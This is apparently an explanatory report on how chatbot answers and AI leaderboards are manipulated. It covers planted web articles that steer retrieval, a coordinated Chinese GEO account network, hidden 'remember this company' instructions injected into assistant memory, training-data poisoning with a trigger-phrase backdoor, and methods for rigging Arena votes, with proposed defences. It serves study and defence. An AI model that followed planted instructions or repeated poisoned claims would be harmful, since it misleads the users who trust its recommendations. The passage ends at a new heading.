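The team ran the same test on two other topics. One was the opinion that AI would replace junior programmers within five years, which people had already discussed at length online. The other was an invented split keyboard that supposedly reduced pressure on the wrists by 62.3%. Only three of the ten tools linked to the articles on each topic, and few answers included the planted details.

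Over the week, 176 of 1,004 answers linked to one of the team's articles. Of these, 129 were about the protocol, 31 about the keyboard and 16 about the opinion. If each topic received about a third of the answers, the success rates were roughly 39%, 9% and 5%.

The opinion competed with many existing pages, but the keyboard's failure is harder to explain, because no one had written about it or the protocol before. The type of question probably made the difference. The protocol questions started with its definition, which only the team's own pages could supply. The keyboard questions were about what suits a certain kind of user and what to buy, and thousands of pages about real keyboards are relevant to those. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

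A follow-up partly supports this explanation. The team wrote posts about ten more inventions, including a toy, a smart-home device and a snack shop, and nine appeared in answers. The tenth, a storage box, did not, apparently because the tools misread its name. Being a product therefore does not explain why the keyboard did less well.

Sellers can easily control a chatbot's answers about a name that only they have used, but few customers will ask about a brand they have never heard of. They ask more general questions, such as which keyboard to buy. Sellers can sometimes get an unknown product recommended in answer to those questions too. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones, but one success doesn't show how often such attempts work.

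### Where to post, and what it costs

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. The Fudan team wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that AI tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The articles on the often-cited sites appeared in answers sooner every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before anything appeared, and on a self-hosted WordPress site nothing appeared after 40 posts in a week.

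Germain needed only one article on his personal site. He is an established journalist, and search engines had presumably already indexed his site. No other page covered his topic, whereas the destinations were real places. A company with a respectable old website may therefore have an advantage over a spammer with forty new pages, as it did when search engines ranked pages by links.

Posting more articles on a favoured site increased total citations, but with diminishing returns. One article on Sohu, a Chinese portal, received 24 citations across the ten tools, while 20 articles received 128, or about 6 each. Each number of articles was tested with a different invented product, so some of the difference may come from the products.

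The researchers also bought the service, paying a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts, at about $1.08 each, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its planted details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, but it shows that the price is no obstacle, and the client loses very little if the vendor's accounts are banned.

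### A network of 1,985 accounts

Experiments can show that the method works, but not how widely it is used. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure its use by one commercial network in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other accounts promoting the same clients, kept those that showed signs of coordination and repeated the process with the new accounts. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to them.

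Hardly anybody reads these accounts directly. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers. Many had names like those of news outlets, and they mixed reposted news with the advertising. The articles mostly promoted ordinary products. Ranked lists with the client at or near the top grew from 16% of the promotional posts from the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

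For one client, a bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, many of which described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overview named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

Across nine assistants, network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages cited in answers to the researchers' shopping questions. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that names the client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Wenxin had the highest share of pages written by network accounts, at 18%, largely because it often cites Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. ChatGPT cited none of the network's pages and no copies of its articles on other sites. However, the researchers tested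 ChatGPT using 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

It is much harder to tell whether the articles changed what the assistants recommended. In a test of 14 clients, the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. No one can say how much of the 52% the network produced without knowing how often the assistants would have named these clients anyway. Clients who published more were not named more often. In some categories nearly every answer named the client, and in others, such as cat food, hardly any did. Tang and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their conclusion that the method works less reliably than its sellers claim seems fair.

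The network had published articles defending a stock-tipping client, but 19 of 25 answers about whether that client was reliable still mentioned a penalty from its regulator. The network was more successful at promoting its own trade, GEO. In 21 of 25 answers to requests for a GEO vendor, the assistants named at least one that the network advertised.

This study covers only retrieval. Its main weakness is the rule for deciding which accounts belong to the network. In a check of 72 accounts, the rule included 60 of the 65 that a human judge had linked to the network, but also five of the seven that the judge considered independent. That result is not encouraging, though seven accounts are too few to show how often the rule wrongly includes independent ones.

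### Why checking the articles is not enough

In March 2026 a consumer programme on Chinese national television showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The programme used ranked lists as its example. The share of the network's main Bilibili posts with rankings in their titles fell from 50% the previous December to 18% by September. Articles framed as answers to shoppers' questions became more common, and the number of active accounts did not fall. The bicycle brand's campaign changed later, around the time China's internet regulator called malicious GEO a form of data poisoning. Its new articles warned that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained where the brand really stood.

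A filter that looks for ranked lists would have missed these pages. Checking that an answer matches its sources doesn't help much either, because an answer can accurately represent a planted page.

Tang and colleagues suggest looking at accounts instead. Ordinary writers rarely praise the same obscure brand on the same day under the same title. Nearly half of the headlines that moved from Bilibili to Baijiahao did so within an hour. StarScout uses a similar clue to find fake GitHub stars. An assistant could also count pages from one coordinated group as a single source, so 188 accounts would carry no more weight than one. Neither research team has tested such a defence, and a vendor could respond by spreading its posts over several weeks and rewriting each headline, which is easy with AI.

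### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

A planted page has to compete with other pages every time somebody asks a question. Some companies have tried to avoid this by changing an assistant's memory. Several assistants save notes about a user, such as a nut allergy or a preference for short answers, and add them to later conversations.

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were hiding instructions behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days the researchers found more than 50 different requests like this from 31 real businesses in 14 industries. Free tools made the buttons easy to create.

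The user's own click delivers the instruction, and the assistant stores it in that user's account, so this is neither training nor web retrieval. It affects one person at a time, but it could influence months of answers on subjects unrelated to the original page, with no link to reveal it. Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction or recommended the company because of it. Microsoft said it had added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. Users can also check their assistant's saved memories and delete what they don't recognise, though few are likely to do so after asking for a summary.

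### What it takes to poison training data

Placing material in training data in order to change a model is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, gave an early estimate of its cost. Some large image collections were only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses later expired, so anyone could buy them and decide what later developers would receive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 about $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images.

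They also pointed out that developers often use periodic copies of Wikipedia. Someone who made a false edit just before the site took a copy could get it into training data, even if an editor removed it minutes later. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they depend on how particular datasets worked at the time. One remedy for the expired addresses was to publish a digital fingerprint of each picture so developers could reject any file that had changed.

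These costs matter only if a small amount of poison can change a model. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, with evidence that larger models need about as many poisoned documents as smaller ones. Researchers had often measured poison as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be safer because they learn from more text. Souly's team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of their training data.

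A cheat could have added only a tiny share of GPT-2's training documents by buying Reddit votes, but after this result, the small size of that share is no longer reassuring alone.

But the behaviour in these experiments was very narrow. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase that an ordinary user would never type, and to behave normally otherwise. The phrase appeared nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text did nothing to contradict what the models had learned about it from the poisoned documents. That may be why the number of poisoned documents required stayed almost constant.

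An advertiser who wanted a model to recommend a certain kettle, by contrast, would have to change its answer to an ordinary question about which the training data already contains a huge amount of honest text. The number of planted documents needed might grow with the amount of honest text, or the attempt might fail. The experiments did not test this. They also measured the gibberish before the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models.

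The Cactus Gravity Protocol succeeded through retrieval under similar conditions, because nobody else had written about it. Through either retrieval or training data, it seems fairly easy to supply all the information a model has about a new name. Changing what it says about a familiar product, such as kettles, would require outweighing everything else written about it. None of the commercial cases from 2026 establishes that a company has done this through training data.

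### When this is ordinary marketing

People in the trade regard GEO as the next stage of SEO, and much of it is unobjectionable. When a manufacturer publishes clear, accurate specifications, chatbots can more easily answer customers' questions about its products. Small firms also reasonably complain that if chatbots repeat only what famous publications have praised, a good hot tub from an unknown company will never come up, just as a new website gets no trust until an established one links to it. Mims thinks the first product a chatbot names is probably a worthwhile option. Nearly all of the Chinese network's articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeits and the like.

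This defence assumes that people can tell when they are reading marketing. A shopper who sees a hot tub company rank itself first on its own blog can tell. But if ten other companies repeat the claim on their blogs under an undisclosed arrangement, it looks like independent agreement. A chatbot may then merge all ten into one confident sentence, removing the last clue that the claim is marketing. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, so Tang and colleagues treat an unlabelled promotional article as covert advertising even if everything in it is accurate.

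The defence is even weaker for health and money, where a bad recommendation does more harm than a disappointing keyboard, and it does not cover fraud. The FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. BGR also describes scammers who got false contact details for real companies into Google's AI answers, so that people trying to contact those companies reached the scammers instead. These are also retrieval cases, and they concern questions that few other pages answer, such as the biography of one obscure man or a company's telephone number.

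On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine, so some of this trade now breaks Google's rules. Enforcing them raises the same problem as bought links did. If Google punishes brands for the planted pages that promote them, anyone could try to get a competitor punished by spending $14 on thirteen clumsy posts praising it. A brand may also have hired an agency in good faith without knowing how it distributes articles, as Tang and colleagues point out. Acting against the accounts that post the promotions avoids both problems, but in the Chinese network more than half of the accounts that joined in 2025 had stopped posting promotions by late October 2026, so a ban would often come too late.

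## False votes and chosen prompts on the Arena model ranking

People choosing a chatbot can look up how the leading models rank on Arena, a public site that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The main ranking comes from users' votes. A company could raise its model's rank by arranging for false votes. It could also do so without false votes, by asking questions that suit the model or by getting other models added to the site.

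### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models side by side, without names. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or leaves without voting. Arena reveals the names only after a vote. Some models appear more often, especially new ones, which need to collect votes quickly.

Arena then fits Bradley–Terry strengths to all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each model. It converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, fixed at 1,114 points as a reference. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes this scale, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the votes and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. Neighbours in the ranking can be less than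 10 points apart, so a small change in the votes may swap them. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, but developers can leave it out when they announce a first place.

### What a higher place is worth

In May 2025 the company behind the site raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. In January 2026 LMArena (2026), as the company then called itself, announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. Sales reached an annual rate of $30 million less than four months after it launched this service.

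By October 2026 the company had changed its name to Arena and raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its valuation had risen about fivefold in 17 months. Arena said its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

These figures show what investors think the evaluation business is worth. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a place in the ranking is worth. The Next Web (2026) calls the ranking the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models, and Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, say that such rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding developers get and, eventually, their revenue. If a higher place raised a developer's annual sales of $1 billion by just 0.1%, it would be worth $1 million a year.

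Arena's customers include developers whose models it ranks, so some of the firms it has to police are also firms that pay it.

### Recognising an anonymous model

Arena hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite. Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this anonymity easy to break. When they asked seven models "Who are you?", each gave its own name or its maker's more than 90% of the time. Arena already discarded votes on answers containing such names, but a cheat might get round the filter by asking for the name in code.

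A less obvious method relies on models' writing habits. The researchers sent the same prompts to 22 models, collected 50 answers per prompt from each, and trained simple classifiers on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, such as maths problems or questions in Spanish, the classifiers could tell most models' answers from those of other models with over 95% accuracy. For the models they reported, answer length alone gave the right result 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

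Those tests used equal numbers of answers from the target model and from the others. On a site with about 130 models, each appears in about 1.5% of pairs, so a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would produce more false alarms than correct identifications. A false alarm mostly wastes a vote, and the researchers allowed for a 5% error rate when they estimated how many votes a cheat would need.

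Those estimates come from a simulation based on Arena's past votes, in which a cheat kept submitting prompts and voted only when he thought he had recognised the target model. The models are from 2024 or earlier.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, from 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
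| LLaMA 13B, from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

LLaMA 13B was easy to move in the ranking partly because it had only 2,443 genuine votes, compared with 47,703 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third row shows an attack on a competitor, in which the cheat votes against ChatGPT-4o whenever it appears, and whichever model is in second place benefits.

If Arena had no defences, an attacker's main expense would be about $440 to build the classifier. Arena already had some defences, and the researchers reported the problem to the company in August 2024 and worked with it on others. Arena's three founders are among the paper's authors. The company said in the paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, which is only mildly reassuring because a successful attempt would presumably have gone unnoticed.

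### Votes on other models

A cheat who votes only when the target model appears skips nearly 99% of the pairs. Min and colleagues showed that votes on those pairs can also raise the target's ranking.

Suppose that voters have never compared models A and B directly, but have compared each with C. A won 60 of its 100 votes against C, and B won 62 of its 100, so B ranks higher. Somebody then casts four false votes for C over B. B now has 62 wins and 42 losses, or 1.48 wins per loss, while A still has 1.5, so A moves ahead of B without any new votes on A.

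Arena's models are all linked through chains of shared opponents, so almost any vote slightly changes every score. Min and colleagues' vote-rigging method uses a classifier to guess both models in each pair. The method then calculates which of the four choices (either model, a tie or no vote) would most help the promoted model catch the one ranked just above it.

They tested this on about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, at first assuming that the cheat always knew which models had written the answers. After 20,000 new pairs, voting only when the target model appeared raised it by an average of four places, while voting on every pair raised it by about ten. In some simulations, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Voting on every pair still raised the target five or six places when it never appeared, so Arena could not stop the cheating by showing a suspicious model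 less often. Adding 100,000 votes by ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

The gains shrank to between four and six places when the cheat could not identify the models in half of the pairs. In a more realistic test, the researchers used a smaller ranking of 25 models and a classifier that picked the right model about 79% of the time. The two versions of their method gained about five and three places on average. The researchers also collected answers from three models on the real site, and the classifier correctly identified the model behind most of them.

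### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings can be this sensitive without any cheating. Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The method might miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking, but any change it finds is real.

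Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in each of the removed votes one of them had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. One of the two GPT-4 versions had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain this.

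The researchers ran the same check on other rankings, including one of basketball teams.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
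| MT-bench, judged by experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The basketball result suggests that first place is fragile in any ranking where the two leaders are nearly equal, not just in chatbot rankings. Jenny Huang and colleagues think MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also covered only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider.

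These were the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never change anything. A cheat can't remove other people's votes, but the result shows which votes matter most. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, a vote changes a score in proportion to how surprising it is. If a leading model is expected to beat a weak one 90% of the time, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it. A cheat trying to move a model past a close rival would therefore do well to vote for weak models whenever they face that rival. A couple of such votes might have been enough to swap the two GPT-4 versions.

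There is no sign that the two votes were fraudulent. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, rated them as unlike what a typical user would prefer, but honest voters can have unusual preferences.

### How a third model can change the winner

The Bradley–Terry method is closely related to the Borda count. A well-known weakness of that election rule is that adding a candidate who cannot win may change who wins.

Suppose that five people compare models A and B. Three prefer B and two prefer A, so B wins. Then somebody adds a third model, C. The three who prefer B rank the models B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, C, B. A first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none:

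- A gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points
- B gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points
- C gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points

A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. C helped A because everyone thinks A is better than C, while two people think B is worse than C.

Arena's users never rank all the models, but their pairwise votes can give the same result as a Borda count. If each of the five people voted once on each pair, A would win seven votes, B six and C two, the same as their Borda points. When all pairs meet equally often, a Bradley–Terry ranking orders the models by total wins, so A would come first there too. Arena's pairs don't meet equally often, so its ranking doesn't match a Borda count exactly.

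### Moving 55 models up the ranking

Fleisig and colleagues suspected that Arena's ranking shared the Borda count's weaknesses. They tested this on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, trying to raise each model's rank in turn as far as they could.

One false-voting strategy, similar to Min and colleagues', calculated the most useful vote for each new pair. With up to 10,000 added votes, or about 10% of the total, it raised models by up to 20 places. It moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places and brought eight into the top five.

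That strategy needs a new set of scores for every possible vote, so the team also tried a rule that a person could follow without a computer. The voter chooses the target model whenever it appears and otherwise chooses the worse answer. The rule raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 models into the top five, more than the elaborate strategy did. It also makes cheating easier, because the voter has to recognise only one model.

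Ten thousand is a lot of votes to fake, but many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000. The easiest models to raise had several others within 50 points above them, so a small increase in score took them past the whole group.

All these results depend on the cheat being able to recognise the models. In a separate test, Fleisig's team compared each answer with what a given model was likely to write. Its best guesses were right over 80% of the time for most models whose weights are public, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for three of OpenAI's models. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. These results were much weaker than those of Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, probably in part because Huang's cheat chose prompts that made the models easy to tell apart, while Fleisig's team used prompts written by ordinary users.

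The second method was to add models, as in the example with C. For each target, the researchers looked for another model that the target beat easily but the target's rivals did not, then added ten copies of that model with the same record of wins and losses. The largest gain was again 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and the average was 2.74 places.

This would be hard to do in secret. Somebody would have to persuade Arena to list ten nearly identical models, and the site's users would have to vote on all of them. But some of the same effect may occur without anyone planning it. When the team removed whole families of models from the data, such as all the Claude models, some of the remaining models moved by as many as four places. Removing the same number of votes at random could explain some of these shifts but not all. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which other models are listed.

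### Honest votes on chosen prompts

In the third method, a cheat finds a kind of question that the target answers unusually well, asks many such questions and votes for whichever answer is better. The target will tend to win these votes, so the cheat does not need to recognise it, vote dishonestly or use extra models.

Fleisig and colleagues tried this with languages. For each target model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 comparisons in that language, copied from existing ones. The largest gain was 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian, and Phi-3 Medium from 46th to 32nd with Scots. Adding only 500 prompts changed the rank of some models.

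A sudden wave of questions in Scots would be easy to spot, but a cheat could choose a less conspicuous kind of prompt. When the team sorted prompts by whether they involved maths, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge, the largest gain in the ranking was 14 places.

The language results may be too high. The team considered any language with at least 20 comparisons and assumed that thousands of new comparisons in that language would turn out the same way. With so few, a model can look excellent in Croatian by luck, and the assumption extends that luck to thousands more comparisons. The team's own statistical analysis is consistent with this, since models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer comparisons. A cheat who asked 10,000 questions in Croatian might find that the target model was not unusually good at it. This is less of a worry for broad subjects such as maths,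 which probably had many more comparisons.

Prompts chosen to change the ranking could also bias later tests of new models. Developers reuse prompts from Arena in these tests, so if someone has filled the collection with questions that suit one model, the tests will favour models like it.

The team got its largest gain, 45 places, without false votes, by adding copies of a helpful model and then chosen prompts. The gain was exceptional, as only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places.

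It is debatable whether asking chosen questions is cheating. A Hungarian teacher who uses Arena every day to compare answers in Hungarian also chooses her questions, and the site would be less useful if it ignored her. The votes become misleading only when somebody floods the site with one kind of question to change a model's rank, and the votes don't show the person's motive.

### Making false votes expensive

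Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users when Yangsibo Huang and colleagues began working with it. They added CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs) and logins to the plan. They estimate the cost of an attack as

(accounts needed × price per account) + (prompts or votes × price of each) + cost of the classifier

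Moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first took 45,000 prompts. If Arena limited each account to 100, a cheater would need 450 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $5 per phone-verified account, they would cost $2,250, which is trivial for a company.

Refusing to count repeated prompts looks far more effective, but cheating could still be profitable. The researchers' classifiers each worked for a single prompt and cost about $2.20 to train, so training them for 45,000 different prompts would cost about $99,000. Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had never seen, with no extra training, so a cheat who used one like it could avoid most of that expense. Even $99,000 is only about a tenth of what the higher place was worth in the $1 million example.

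Arena can also look for people who vote strangely. One test calculates how likely a user's votes would be if the user had the same preferences as everyone else. It catches a cheat who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores so that Arena could detect cheats who vote according to them. Larger errors make these cheats easier to detect, but they also make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

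Min and colleagues also evaded such tests by having their cheat cast about 20% of its votes normally. The detection rate fell to 20%, and the target lost less than 15% of its gain. As a defence, they tried discarding every vote in which a model lost despite having more than a 70% chance of winning. This reduced the gains from nine or ten places to six or seven, and would probably have removed the two votes that decided first place in Jenny Huang and colleagues' data. But it also discards honest votes for underrated models, which are the votes most needed to correct the ranking.

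Fleisig and colleagues recommend that Arena stop people from looking at many pairs without voting. That would hinder a cheat who waits for a particular model to appear, but not one who votes on every pair.

Arena can discard suspicious votes without punishing the model they favour, so nobody can frame a competitor by casting false votes for its model. But discarding false votes, like ignoring bought links, does little to deter cheats.

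### Changing how the votes count

None of these measures stops people from adding models or choosing prompts. To counter added models, Fleisig and colleagues borrowed a variant of the Borda count in which a first place earns one point, a second place half a point, a third place a third of a point and so on, so low places matter much less. In the example with five voters, B would get 3 × 1 + 2 × 1/3 = 3.67 points and A would get 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1 = 3.5, so adding C would no longer change the winner. A's supporters could still win by adding more models. If A's two supporters ranked three models like C between A and B, and everyone else ranked those models below both, B would drop to 3.4 points and lose.

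Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in elections, and Nauru uses the variant. Researchers have found voters and politicians in both countries trying similar tricks, which seem to work much less well in Nauru.

Arena has no complete rankings from individual voters, so the team ranked the models by their head-to-head results and gave more weight to wins by models near the top. The best compromise mixed three parts of this harmonic weighting with one part ordinary weighting. It cut the largest gain from added models from 15 places to eight but raised the average gain slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. Harmonic weighting alone did worse than the mix, with a largest gain of 12 places and an average of 4.39.

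The compromise is a modest success. It prevents the largest jumps in rank, but a developer would usually be happy to gain two or three places, which is as easy as before. It also slightly changes the order of the models when nobody is cheating. The team did not test it against false votes or chosen prompts.

To counter chosen prompts, the team suggests sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that adding 10,000 questions in Croatian would not increase Croatian's total weight. This could make cheating easier if the groups were very unequal in size. If Scots counted as much as English, each of the few votes in Scots would have much more effect than a vote in English, and a cheat would need far fewer of them. The team also describes a formula that gives similar comparisons less weight as they accumulate, but has not tested it on Arena's data.

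### Larger rankings and new models

All of these results come from simulations using old votes. No team tried to change a model's rank on the live site, since that would have misled its users. The simulations therefore can't show how many false votes would have got past Arena's defences, or whether the company would have noticed a model rising unusually fast.

Having more votes gives a ranking some protection. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their tests on sets of votes from a quarter to twice the original size and found that the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion. Arena's main text ranking now has more than five million votes. If the pattern holds at that size, which nobody has tested, moving many models up two or three places would take about 100,000 false votes instead of 2,000, and the largest gains would take about 500,000 instead of 10,000. Arena's rankings for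 coding and web search have only about as many votes as the set in the study, so they are probably much easier to manipulate.

The site's vote total can also give a false sense of security, because the number of votes a model has received matters more. A new model starts with none, even in a ranking with five million. Arena also shows new models more often, so a cheat would need fewer prompts to find one. A developer probably also wants a high rank most in the first weeks after a release, when journalists and customers are deciding whether the model is worth their attention.

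## How AI developers raise their own ranking scores

A developer can also raise its ranking on Arena even when every vote is honest. Arena's rules allow developers to test many versions of a model and publish only the one that scored best, and to train a model on the questions Arena's users ask and the answers they prefer.

### Twenty-seven versions before one release

In the month before Meta released its Llama 4 family of language models in April 2025, it had 27 unreleased models on Arena under invented names. Singh, Nan and colleagues found them by sampling contests on the site (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Between January and March, Google had ten such models and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 in Arena's separate ranking for questions about images.

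In March 2024, Arena, then run by the research group LMSYS, published rules for testing unreleased models. A developer could enter a model anonymously, wait until its score was stable and receive the result privately, or withdraw the model early (LMSYS, 2024). Arena ranked only models that the public could use, so nobody outside saw the scores of versions that the developer dropped.

Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed to the published rules and said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It added that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the AI company that employs many of the study's authors. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old rules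 were unclear and could have disadvantaged small laboratories that didn't know about the option.

### The luckiest version

Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ, because each score depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. On average, the highest of two scores is 0.56 standard errors above the true value, the highest of ten is 1.54 above and the highest of 27 is about two above. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a limit of ten would remove less than a quarter of it. Singh and colleagues recommend a limit of three at a time, which would remove more than half.

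The gain from publishing only the best-scoring version depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and it estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points. With that standard error, testing 27 versions would gain about 10 points.

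A gain of ten points can matter near the top of Arena's ranking, where scores are close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 56 points, so adjacent models were about 3 points apart on average, and ten more points would have moved a model up about three places.

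LMArena argues more convincingly that the error shrinks after a release, because people keep voting and their new votes were not used to choose the version. If 3,000 test votes overrate a model by 10 points, another 3,000 votes should roughly halve the error, and 27,000 more should reduce it to about one point. But the developer has already announced the higher score by then.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from this kind of chance. Two different late versions of a larger model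 scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may have been a real difference between the versions.

### What the 112% measures

Every contest also gives the developers of both models a new user question. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees all the questions sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on another company's computers could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. When the researchers increased the number of versions of their own model on the site from one to three, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

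"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that 41 fully open-source models had together received only 8.9% of the data from Chatbot Arena, the ranking site run by LMArena. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. The paper put another 83 models, whose weights anyone can download, in a separate group that had received 29.7%. Its two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

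Old questions are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the December 2024 questions the team examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To find out how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The team compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

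The study's widely quoted gain of 112% is a relative increase in win rate against one small model, from 23.5% to 49.9%, so it doesn't mean that a model's Arena score doubled. It measures the effect of training on Arena's data, although some later accounts attribute it to submitting many versions.

LMArena objected that no humans voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues used ArenaHard instead because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation is weaker support than it looks, since two measures can stop correlating once developers train for one of them. The experiment does show that the benefit was narrow. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the copy trained on the most Arena data scored 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% scored by the copy trained on none.

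### Llama 4 Maverick

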